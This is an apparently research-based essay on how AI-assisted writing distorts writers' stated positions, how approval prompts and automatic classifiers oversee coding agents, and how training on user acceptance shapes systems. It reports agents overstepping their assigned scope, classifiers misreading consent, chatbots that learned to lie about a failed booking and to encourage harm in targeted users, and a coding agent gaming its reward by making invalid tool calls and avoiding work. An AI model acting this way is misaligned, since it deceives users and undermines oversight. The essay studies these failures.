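In 1,477 cases, writers who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. That is 52.1% of the cases in which they preferred it and about a third of all cases. If they were right, some of the changes that Röttger and colleagues call distortion were corrections. Someone with a strong opinion may write a paragraph that sounds half-hearted because they find writing hard.

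The measure of distortion can't settle this, because it compares the AI version with the writer's text and not with the writer's opinion. These invented figures show the difference for two people:

| | Writer's own rating | Readers' estimate from own paragraph | Readers' estimate from AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 85 | 68 | 83 |
| Second writer | 60 | 63 | 78 |

The AI version makes both writers look 15 points more extreme. This reduces the error from 17 points to 2 for the first writer but raises it from 3 to 18 for the second.

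In a supplementary analysis, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident the writers were, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. Research on AI editing has similar findings. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI rewriting keeps the core content of a text but makes styles more alike. For part of that research, people had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that the researchers could infer those traits less accurately once AI had edited the writing.

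So the AI versions don't represent writers better on average. They could still represent writers better in the third of cases where writers said they did, if the AI versions in the other cases were bad enough to outweigh those gains.

The writers' own judgement is weak evidence either way. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. By a computer measure of style, the edited drafts were still closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing. Yet participants thought the edited drafts represented them just as well as texts they had written alone. They may have missed traces of the AI's style. Baumler and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that the measure picks up features people don't consider part of their style.

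Writers may also think a draft matches their opinion because it is well written. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited abstracts of scientific papers were more confident in the result when they started from AI text, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how readable people found the abstract. Some of Röttger's writers may also have changed their minds while reading the draft, as people did in the autocomplete experiments, and judged it against their new opinion.

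Much of the data needed to decide the question already exists. The writers rated their agreement before they saw a draft, and readers estimated each writer's position from both paragraphs. Researchers could calculate how far each estimate was from the writer's rating, as in the table above, and look separately at the 1,477 cases. If the writers were right, readers' estimates should be closer to the earlier rating when they read the AI version. The three kinds of input should be analyzed separately, because a model that received the rating could simply state it. The analysis would also have to account for the possibility that writers and readers use the scale differently.

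The bullet points could provide a second test, because writers listed their reasons in them before seeing the draft. A draft can match the writer's level of support but give reasons that aren't the writer's. When the model received only the rating, judges could count how many of the writer's listed reasons appear in the draft and how many of the draft's reasons the writer never listed.

Researchers would need new data to tell whether writers favor AI drafts because the drafts match their opinions or because they read well. An editor could polish each writer's own paragraph without changing its claims or hedges, and the writer could then choose which better reflects their opinion, the edited version or the AI's. If writers still chose the AI version, readability would no longer be a good explanation.

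### Limits of the study

All the participants were in the UK, and all the writing was about politics, where readers pay close attention to a writer's position. Distortions may be different in a job application or a letter to a friend. The readers were also strangers who saw one paragraph. A longtime colleague would have other evidence of how confident or well educated the writer is, and might notice that the paragraph didn't sound like them.

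The writers also had nothing at stake. People might edit more carefully if an employer or a voter would read the result, and they might put more effort into their own paragraph, which would reduce the AI's advantage in clarity and information. The three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by more capable ones, but *Stance Drift* shows that at least one later model, GPT-5.4, still tends to turn moderate positions into strong ones.

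The procedure also differed from ordinary use because the writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote at least 100 words before they saw the draft. This gave them something to check it against, which probably made them harder to influence. Someone who asks an AI for a paragraph to avoid writing one has done none of this, and may not decide how strongly they agree until they read the AI's paragraph.

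## Approval prompts of AI agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and personal agents can send emails, move files and spend money. Before some of these actions, the agent shows an approval prompt that states the action and asks for permission. A yes authorises the action, so its faithfulness depends on whether the agent did what the user meant to permit and nothing more.

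Users of AI agents describe the task in their own words and can usually interrupt with new instructions. But approval prompts mostly take a yes or a no, and a long task can produce a lot of them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that one request to "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined.

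### What a yes covers

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked to run a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file afterwards. The script would change one word, but the user had to work that out from the code. The user could approve the script and also tell Codex not to ask again for "sed -i", the part of the script that edits a file in place.

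When an agent asks to run a script, a plain "yes" lets the script run once. Answering "yes, and don't ask again" also lets the agent use the script's editing command later, on other files and for other reasons. Codex users can also approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. One click on "don't ask again" can authorise many actions that the user never sees.

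Standing permissions are common and often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of the company's coding agent had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. Someone may allow Python only to stop prompts about one test script, but the rule lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, and that the systems have no principled way to narrow it again.

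Users can grant some permissions without clicking anything. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer that typically covers the current project and has no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate policy for when Codex must stop and ask. Someone who opens a project in Codex may therefore have permitted hundreds of edits before the first prompt appears.

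### The command, its effects and its purpose

A user can approve a command without knowing its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Even a user who knows the effects may not have wanted them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to edit.

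Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Both users had decided what they wanted done but had not specified the target. A prompt could have let them correct the target if it named the target in terms they recognised.

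A refusal is ambiguous too. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. After a while it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Developers design agents to look for another way after a refusal, which helps if the user objected only to that step but breaches their trust if they objected to the whole idea. Salerno and colleagues contrast "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with a ban on any action that requires the password, but a single "no" button doesn't let the user specify which they mean.

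### How people answer prompts

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About 77% took more care when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

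A third said they had become less careful over time. "It's asking for similar permissions," one interviewee said. "So after that, I stopped caring." Others approved without much thought because they had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that a system shouldn't assume the person wants the same decision in future. The evidence is self-reported by volunteers recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

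Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files or of flaws that would let them do so. In many, an agent had overwritten or deleted someone's work. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because there are too many of them.

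The AI model contributed to the problem in 168 of the reports, and the software that runs its commands contributed in 218. The collection can't show how often approval prompts prevent harm, because a user who refuses a bad command has no harm to report.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

When Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, it said users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August it put the figure at 97%, which it took as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

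A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them. If one request in 200 is for something the user doesn't want, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. An automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of those, or 99%.

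A better test is to show people a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have blocked 943, only six more than the check alone.

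The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also risked nothing of their own, because they worked in an environment built for the study, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the testers caught only one in seven dangerous commands overall, so careful reading can't have been the norm, at least in this setting.

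### Approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users who approve nearly every command evidently do object to some proposals. A plan describes the work in terms close to the user's request, and it arrives before the agent has done anything, so rejecting it wastes little work. Some of the rejections are probably requests for a revision, and plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, so we can't infer from the gap how much more attention users give to plans.

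A user who approves a plan authorises a purpose and a rough method, and leaves the commands to the agent. Most users are more likely to have an opinion about the purpose and method than about the commands, but the agent may depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A user who approves "remove unused files" and doesn't check again lets the agent decide which files are unused.

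A check partway through can catch such a departure. Salerno's paper describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have ruined every later step.

### Showing the consequences

Some harmful requests look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are fine, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

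One study tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from scripted scenarios and could only approve or deny them. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user in the scenario had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
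| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action and describes how the action relates to the restriction, for example that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It leaves the user to decide whether this breaks the restriction, and the user can open the log entries that support the description.

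Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence helped further. After adjustment, this design did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

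The drawbacks of the consequence view would matter more in ordinary use, where few requests are unsafe. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. They would approve five or six of the unsafe requests with the short description, and two or three with the consequence view. But with the consequence view they would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of 82 and, at the median speeds, spend just over nine hours on the prompts instead of four and a half. People would probably also read less closely if nearly every request were safe. The consequence view makes most sense for a small number of important requests.

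It also depends on an accurate record of what the agent has done. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, the software that tracks this detected 89.2% of 120 violations. They want a further study with some deliberately wrong summaries, to see whether people notice. A confidently worded summary that leaves out the raw invoice rows might be worse than no summary, since a user who trusts it has less reason to look at the log.

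### Setting rules in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a personal agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on an AI model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

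The rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they often said yes when the prompts came. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically.

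People chose "ask" so often that their rules settled little, but that doesn't explain why they did worse than people who had no rules and answered every prompt. The 140 rules imply 35 people and 245 chances for the agent to overreach, so the 15 automatic actions account for at most 6 points of the 20-point difference. People who had written rules must also have approved overreach more readily when asked. Perhaps they felt the rules already protected them, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

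These participants were also judging tasks that Yan had assigned. Some may have approved an unrequested action because it seemed useful. With a real inbox, a user might welcome such an action, or might agree to it only because the agent suggested it.

### Letting the user change the proposal

A "modify" option would let someone approve part of an action, such as deleting the local branches but leaving the shared ones. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested one, but some evidence suggests that people need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) classified 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which a yes or no can't convey.

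Reasons also seem to help agents recover from a refusal. When OpenAI's automatic reviewer denies a request, it returns an explanation, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They don't compare this with refusals that come without an explanation, so the explanation may not be the only cause. A user who could answer "not this file" or "not this approach" would at least remove the ambiguity that troubled Salerno's interviewee.

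If the user changes a proposal, the agent should show the new version before acting. Otherwise the user has approved their own correction without seeing how the agent interpreted it.

### Asking only about what cannot be undone

In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt its user about four times in 500 actions. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and the rate will vary a lot between tasks. For example, an agent that handles someone's correspondence can't take back any message it sends.

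Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts say whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings if it can't. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, makes more actions reversible by keeping an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because disclosure can't be undone. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, so the final approval covers the effects of the agent's commands rather than the commands themselves.

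On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so the user had to reject them. A tired user might not do so, because one review at the end may cover hundreds of changes. A user who wants 95 of 100 changes but can only accept or reject them all must either accept the five unwanted ones or lose the other 95.

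### Automatic screening

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in the user's place. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, handles requests to act outside the sandbox. In the deployment that Trębacz and colleagues describe, it reduced interruptions from 720 to three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as changing only the reviewer and leaving the limits on the agent the same.

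The reviewer has to infer from the conversation what the user would have said. Before launch, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), it treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as consent to the new one.

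Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its later experiment suggests that few people are that careful. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

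### Whether fewer prompts leave the user with less say

The argument for fewer prompts is that attention is limited, so users have more control when they get few enough prompts to read each one. A person who answers 200 prompts a day will read few of them properly, and the important one looks much like the rest. Trębacz and colleagues add that interruptions drive people to turn off all restrictions or to write rules so broad that they have the same effect.

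Wang and colleagues object that only the user knows what the user wants. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out a lot, and no model can recover a preference that nobody has expressed. They also cite industry practice. In April 2026, none of the 21 systems they examined relied on an AI model alone to check actions against the user's intent. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic has made such a check the default. Their point about missing information still stands, because a more accurate classifier won't supply what the user left out.

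The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Anthropic's testers failed to stop commands that almost anyone would call dangerous, and a classifier can learn to recognise those. But a safe action can still be one the user didn't want, as when an agent asked to shorten a report cuts the paragraph that thanks a colleague. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review and reverse the edits later. That is a sensible safety rule, but it protects the user's wishes only if the user reviews the edits.

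Some users do seem to keep watching. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt.

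Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep overseeing AI agents well. They cite a long line of automation research in which operators who rarely needed to intervene lost the skill and awareness to do it well. They think constant prompts would not solve this, because routine approval also weakens judgement. They want developers to choose when to interrupt people and to help them understand what the agent is doing at those moments.

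Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails. A user who dislikes how the classifier interprets "clean up" may have to go back to approving everything by hand.

To interrupt an agent, a user has to notice a problem in time and explain it, usually by typing. Someone who types two words a minute could answer a prompt with one click but might need several minutes to write a correction, and the agent may finish first. Replacing prompts with the option to interrupt therefore takes much more control away from that person than from the programmers in Anthropic's data.

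## Training systems on what users accept

Companies log which suggestions people accept and reject, and use the logs to judge their systems and, increasingly, to train them. Code completion is a well-documented case. A tool such as GitHub Copilot shows grey text ahead of a programmer's cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it and usually rejects it by continuing to type. The programmers in this section could all type their own code and edit whatever they accepted, so none of them were limited to accepting or rejecting suggestions.

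### How acceptance rate became the measure

GitHub wanted to know whether Copilot made programmers more productive but couldn't measure this directly. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 users' survey answers to four weeks of their usage data. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. This acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than any other measure, including the share of accepted code that was still unchanged 30 seconds to ten minutes later.

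The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Some of that may not come from the suggestions, because someone who likes Copilot may both accept more of them and give it better ratings. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and thought closer study would need other methods. In 2026 it is still one of the main figures on GitHub's usage dashboard.

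Whether someone accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time with these labels and 61.9% without them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions also tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share in the past.

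### Why acceptance favours short suggestions

Longer suggestions are more likely to contain something the programmer doesn't want. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five lines of a five-line suggestion will be right only 59% of the time. A tool can therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering one line at a time, even when it could have written all five.

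Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on Copilot logs to predict which suggestions programmers would accept. They then took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to find the fragment with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. When part of the solution was already on the screen, that fragment was no longer than a fifth of the full solution in more than 60 problems, and a single token (roughly a word or symbol) in at least 40. The bias toward short fragments did not appear when the model was given only a description of the problem. No programmers saw these fragments, and the model may have learned the bias from Copilot's own short suggestions.

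GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the company originally optimised Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, and that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. Its next model delivered 20% more of these characters, with a 12% higher acceptance rate. But an early version made its suggestions too long by padding the code with comments, so GitHub introduced a penalty for unnecessary ones.

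### When to show nothing

Reading a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it. Mozannar and colleagues worked out how likely acceptance must be for a suggestion to save time on average:

minimum chance of acceptance = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code unaided − time to edit the accepted suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check. Writing the code would take 20 seconds, and fixing the suggestion after accepting it would take 8, so accepting it saves 12 seconds, not counting the check. If the chance that the user will accept the suggestion is below 3/12, or 25%, the tool should show nothing.

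These times are hard to predict, so Mozannar and colleagues built a filter based mainly on the chance of acceptance and tested it on logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, leaving 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 38%, although no suggestion had improved and programmers would have accepted fewer of them. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect is too high. Their formula removes 4.6% of the acceptances, when the hidden acceptances are 4.6% of all suggestions.)

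Results from a deployed product show a similar pattern. GitHub reports that the November 2025 release of its next-edit model, which suggests changes to existing code, showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version it replaced and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted, total acceptances fell by about 4.5%. The change probably helped users, because many had complained of too many interruptions and they hid suggestions less often after the release. But the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the model got better at working out what they meant.

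The interface can matter as much as the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored. Users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, although the model had not changed. A later update combined other interface changes with a new model that can respond with no edit. Dismissals fell by about 10%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Programmers did not keep significantly more or less of the suggested code.

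### A bland proposal and an exact one

In this invented example, a programmer has written code that opens a file and must decide what happens if the file is missing. Forty percent of programmers in this situation want the program to stop and name the missing file. The rest want various other things, such as creating a new file or asking the user to choose another.

The tool can offer exact code that stops the program and names the file, or a bland line that prints "Something went wrong". The exact code is accepted by 95% of programmers who want that behaviour and 5% of those who don't. Nobody quite wants the bland line, but it will do as a placeholder, so 60% of programmers in both groups accept it. Ten minutes later, four in five of those who accepted the bland line have replaced it. Programmers who wanted the exact code have kept it, and the few others who accepted it have replaced it.

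| What earns points | Bland line | Exact code | Showing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an acceptance | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 | Bland line |
| 1 for an acceptance, −1 for a rejection | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0 | Bland line |
| 1 for an acceptance, −2 for a rejection | −0.20 | −0.77 | 0 | Showing nothing |
| 1 if the accepted code is still there after ten minutes | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0 | Exact code |
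| 1 if the finished code does what the tool proposed, accepted or not | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0 | Exact code |

Penalizing rejections makes the tool show a suggestion only when users are likely enough to accept it. The penalty can never rank the exact code above the bland line, because both scores still depend only on the chance of acceptance. Rewarding retention does change the ranking, because most people who settled for the bland line later fixed it.

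Someone who can only accept or reject proposals can't fix them afterward. Every accepted proposal stays, so the retention scores become 0.60 for the bland line and 0.41 for the exact code, and the bland line again scores higher. Retention is therefore a much better measure for programmers than for the people who depend most on proposals.

Better information about the user's intent also helps. If the surrounding code implied a 70% chance that the programmer wanted the exact behaviour, the exact code would be accepted 68% of the time and would score highest even on acceptance alone. That chance has to be above 61% for the exact code to score highest on acceptance, but only about 13% when the tool is also rewarded for retention.

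*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model that predicts where in a file a programmer's next change belongs. The training reward was higher the closer the prediction was to where the programmer's cursor went next, and lower for unnecessary jumps. In use, the retrained model increased the amount of code written with suggestions and reduced rejections. Cursor movements are good evidence of intent if the programmer made them without seeing a suggestion. Otherwise, the suggestion may have led the programmer there.

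### Whether accepted code stays

Users often edit a suggestion after accepting it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), students sometimes accepted a suggestion by typing it out themselves, and in 53 of 71 such cases they modified it immediately afterwards. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tracks a "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error message.

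People may keep code because it does what they wanted or because they haven't looked at it closely. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites figures from Cursor showing that the share of AI-generated code still present after an hour rose from 76% to 81%. The same figures show developers' average weekly output growing from about 3,600 lines to 8,600, which could leave less time to review each line.

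Following code for longer also has problems, because the result can depend on how the data are analysed. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared code that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, and found that the agents' code was no more likely to be changed soon afterwards. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then analysed the data in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in nearly all of these analyses. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When it allowed for lines in the same project often changing together, only three comparisons showed this.

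### Intent, tolerance and changed wants

A higher acceptance rate alone can't show whether a system has learned what users intend or what they will tolerate, or whether users have come to want what it offers. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company planned to start training on individual subscribers' data, including the suggestions they accept or modify, on 24 April unless they opted out.

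A company could find out by hiding suggestions at random moments and comparing them with what people write unaided. Suppose retraining raises the acceptance rate from 25% to 35%:

- If the new model has learned intent, its hidden suggestions will match people's unaided writing better than the old model's do, including writing from before they had the tool.
- If it has learned tolerance, people will accept more of its suggestions, but the hidden ones will match their unaided writing no better.
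- If people's wants have changed, their recent unaided writing will have moved towards the suggestions, compared with what they wrote before.

Programmers' habits also change for other reasons, so the last comparison would need a group of similar people who never had the tool.

Learning tolerance is a risk outside programming too, since Röttger's writers chose the AI's drafts less often when the drafts were less distorted.

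### When a system can change what people want

Many methods for training AI assume that a person's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. A reward function scores each outcome by how much the person values it. In the paper's model, those scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Designers then have to choose which state of mind's scores to use when judging the result.

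In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories adds up to 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he originally would never have wanted it to.

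A writing tool trained to maximise acceptances over several months could have the same incentive. Even if nobody instructed it to change the user's taste, it might suggest a style the user dislikes, losing some acceptances at first but gaining many more once the user got used to it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. Judging outcomes by Bob's final opinion rewards the system for converting him, even in a single step. Judging them by his initial opinion protects him in this example, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to hold him to that view even after he changed his mind. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan slow persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait, which reduces trust later.

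The paper also considers allowing only policies that the person would judge at least as good as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this test. The rule could also block useful influence, since the same numbers could describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable. The paper is theoretical and doesn't show how often real systems have incentives to influence users or act on them.

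### Training on simulated users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more responses like those with good ratings and fewer like those with bad ones.

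In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a second scenario, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The second scenario is closest to Bob's case because the chatbot influenced what users decided to do, whereas the false booking only hid from users that they hadn't got what they wanted.

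In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour when users rewarded it for doing so, even when only 2% of the simulated users did. It learned to recognise those users from their background, encouraging only them and giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, so a company that relied on such tests or on average ratings could easily miss the problem.

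The attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another AI model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking instead. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

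Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that manipulation would earn better ratings, and the scenarios involved no real users. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people would rate manipulation more highly. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

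### Training on real users' responses

Cursor trains its systems on how customers respond to them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete, and found it highly effective. It now uses a similar method on its coding agent, Composer, which users direct by typing instructions. Cursor can release a version, convert users' responses into rewards, retrain the model and release the next version in about five hours. In a test on real usage, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

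Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. When silence carries no penalty, an agent can avoid every penalty by not doing the work.

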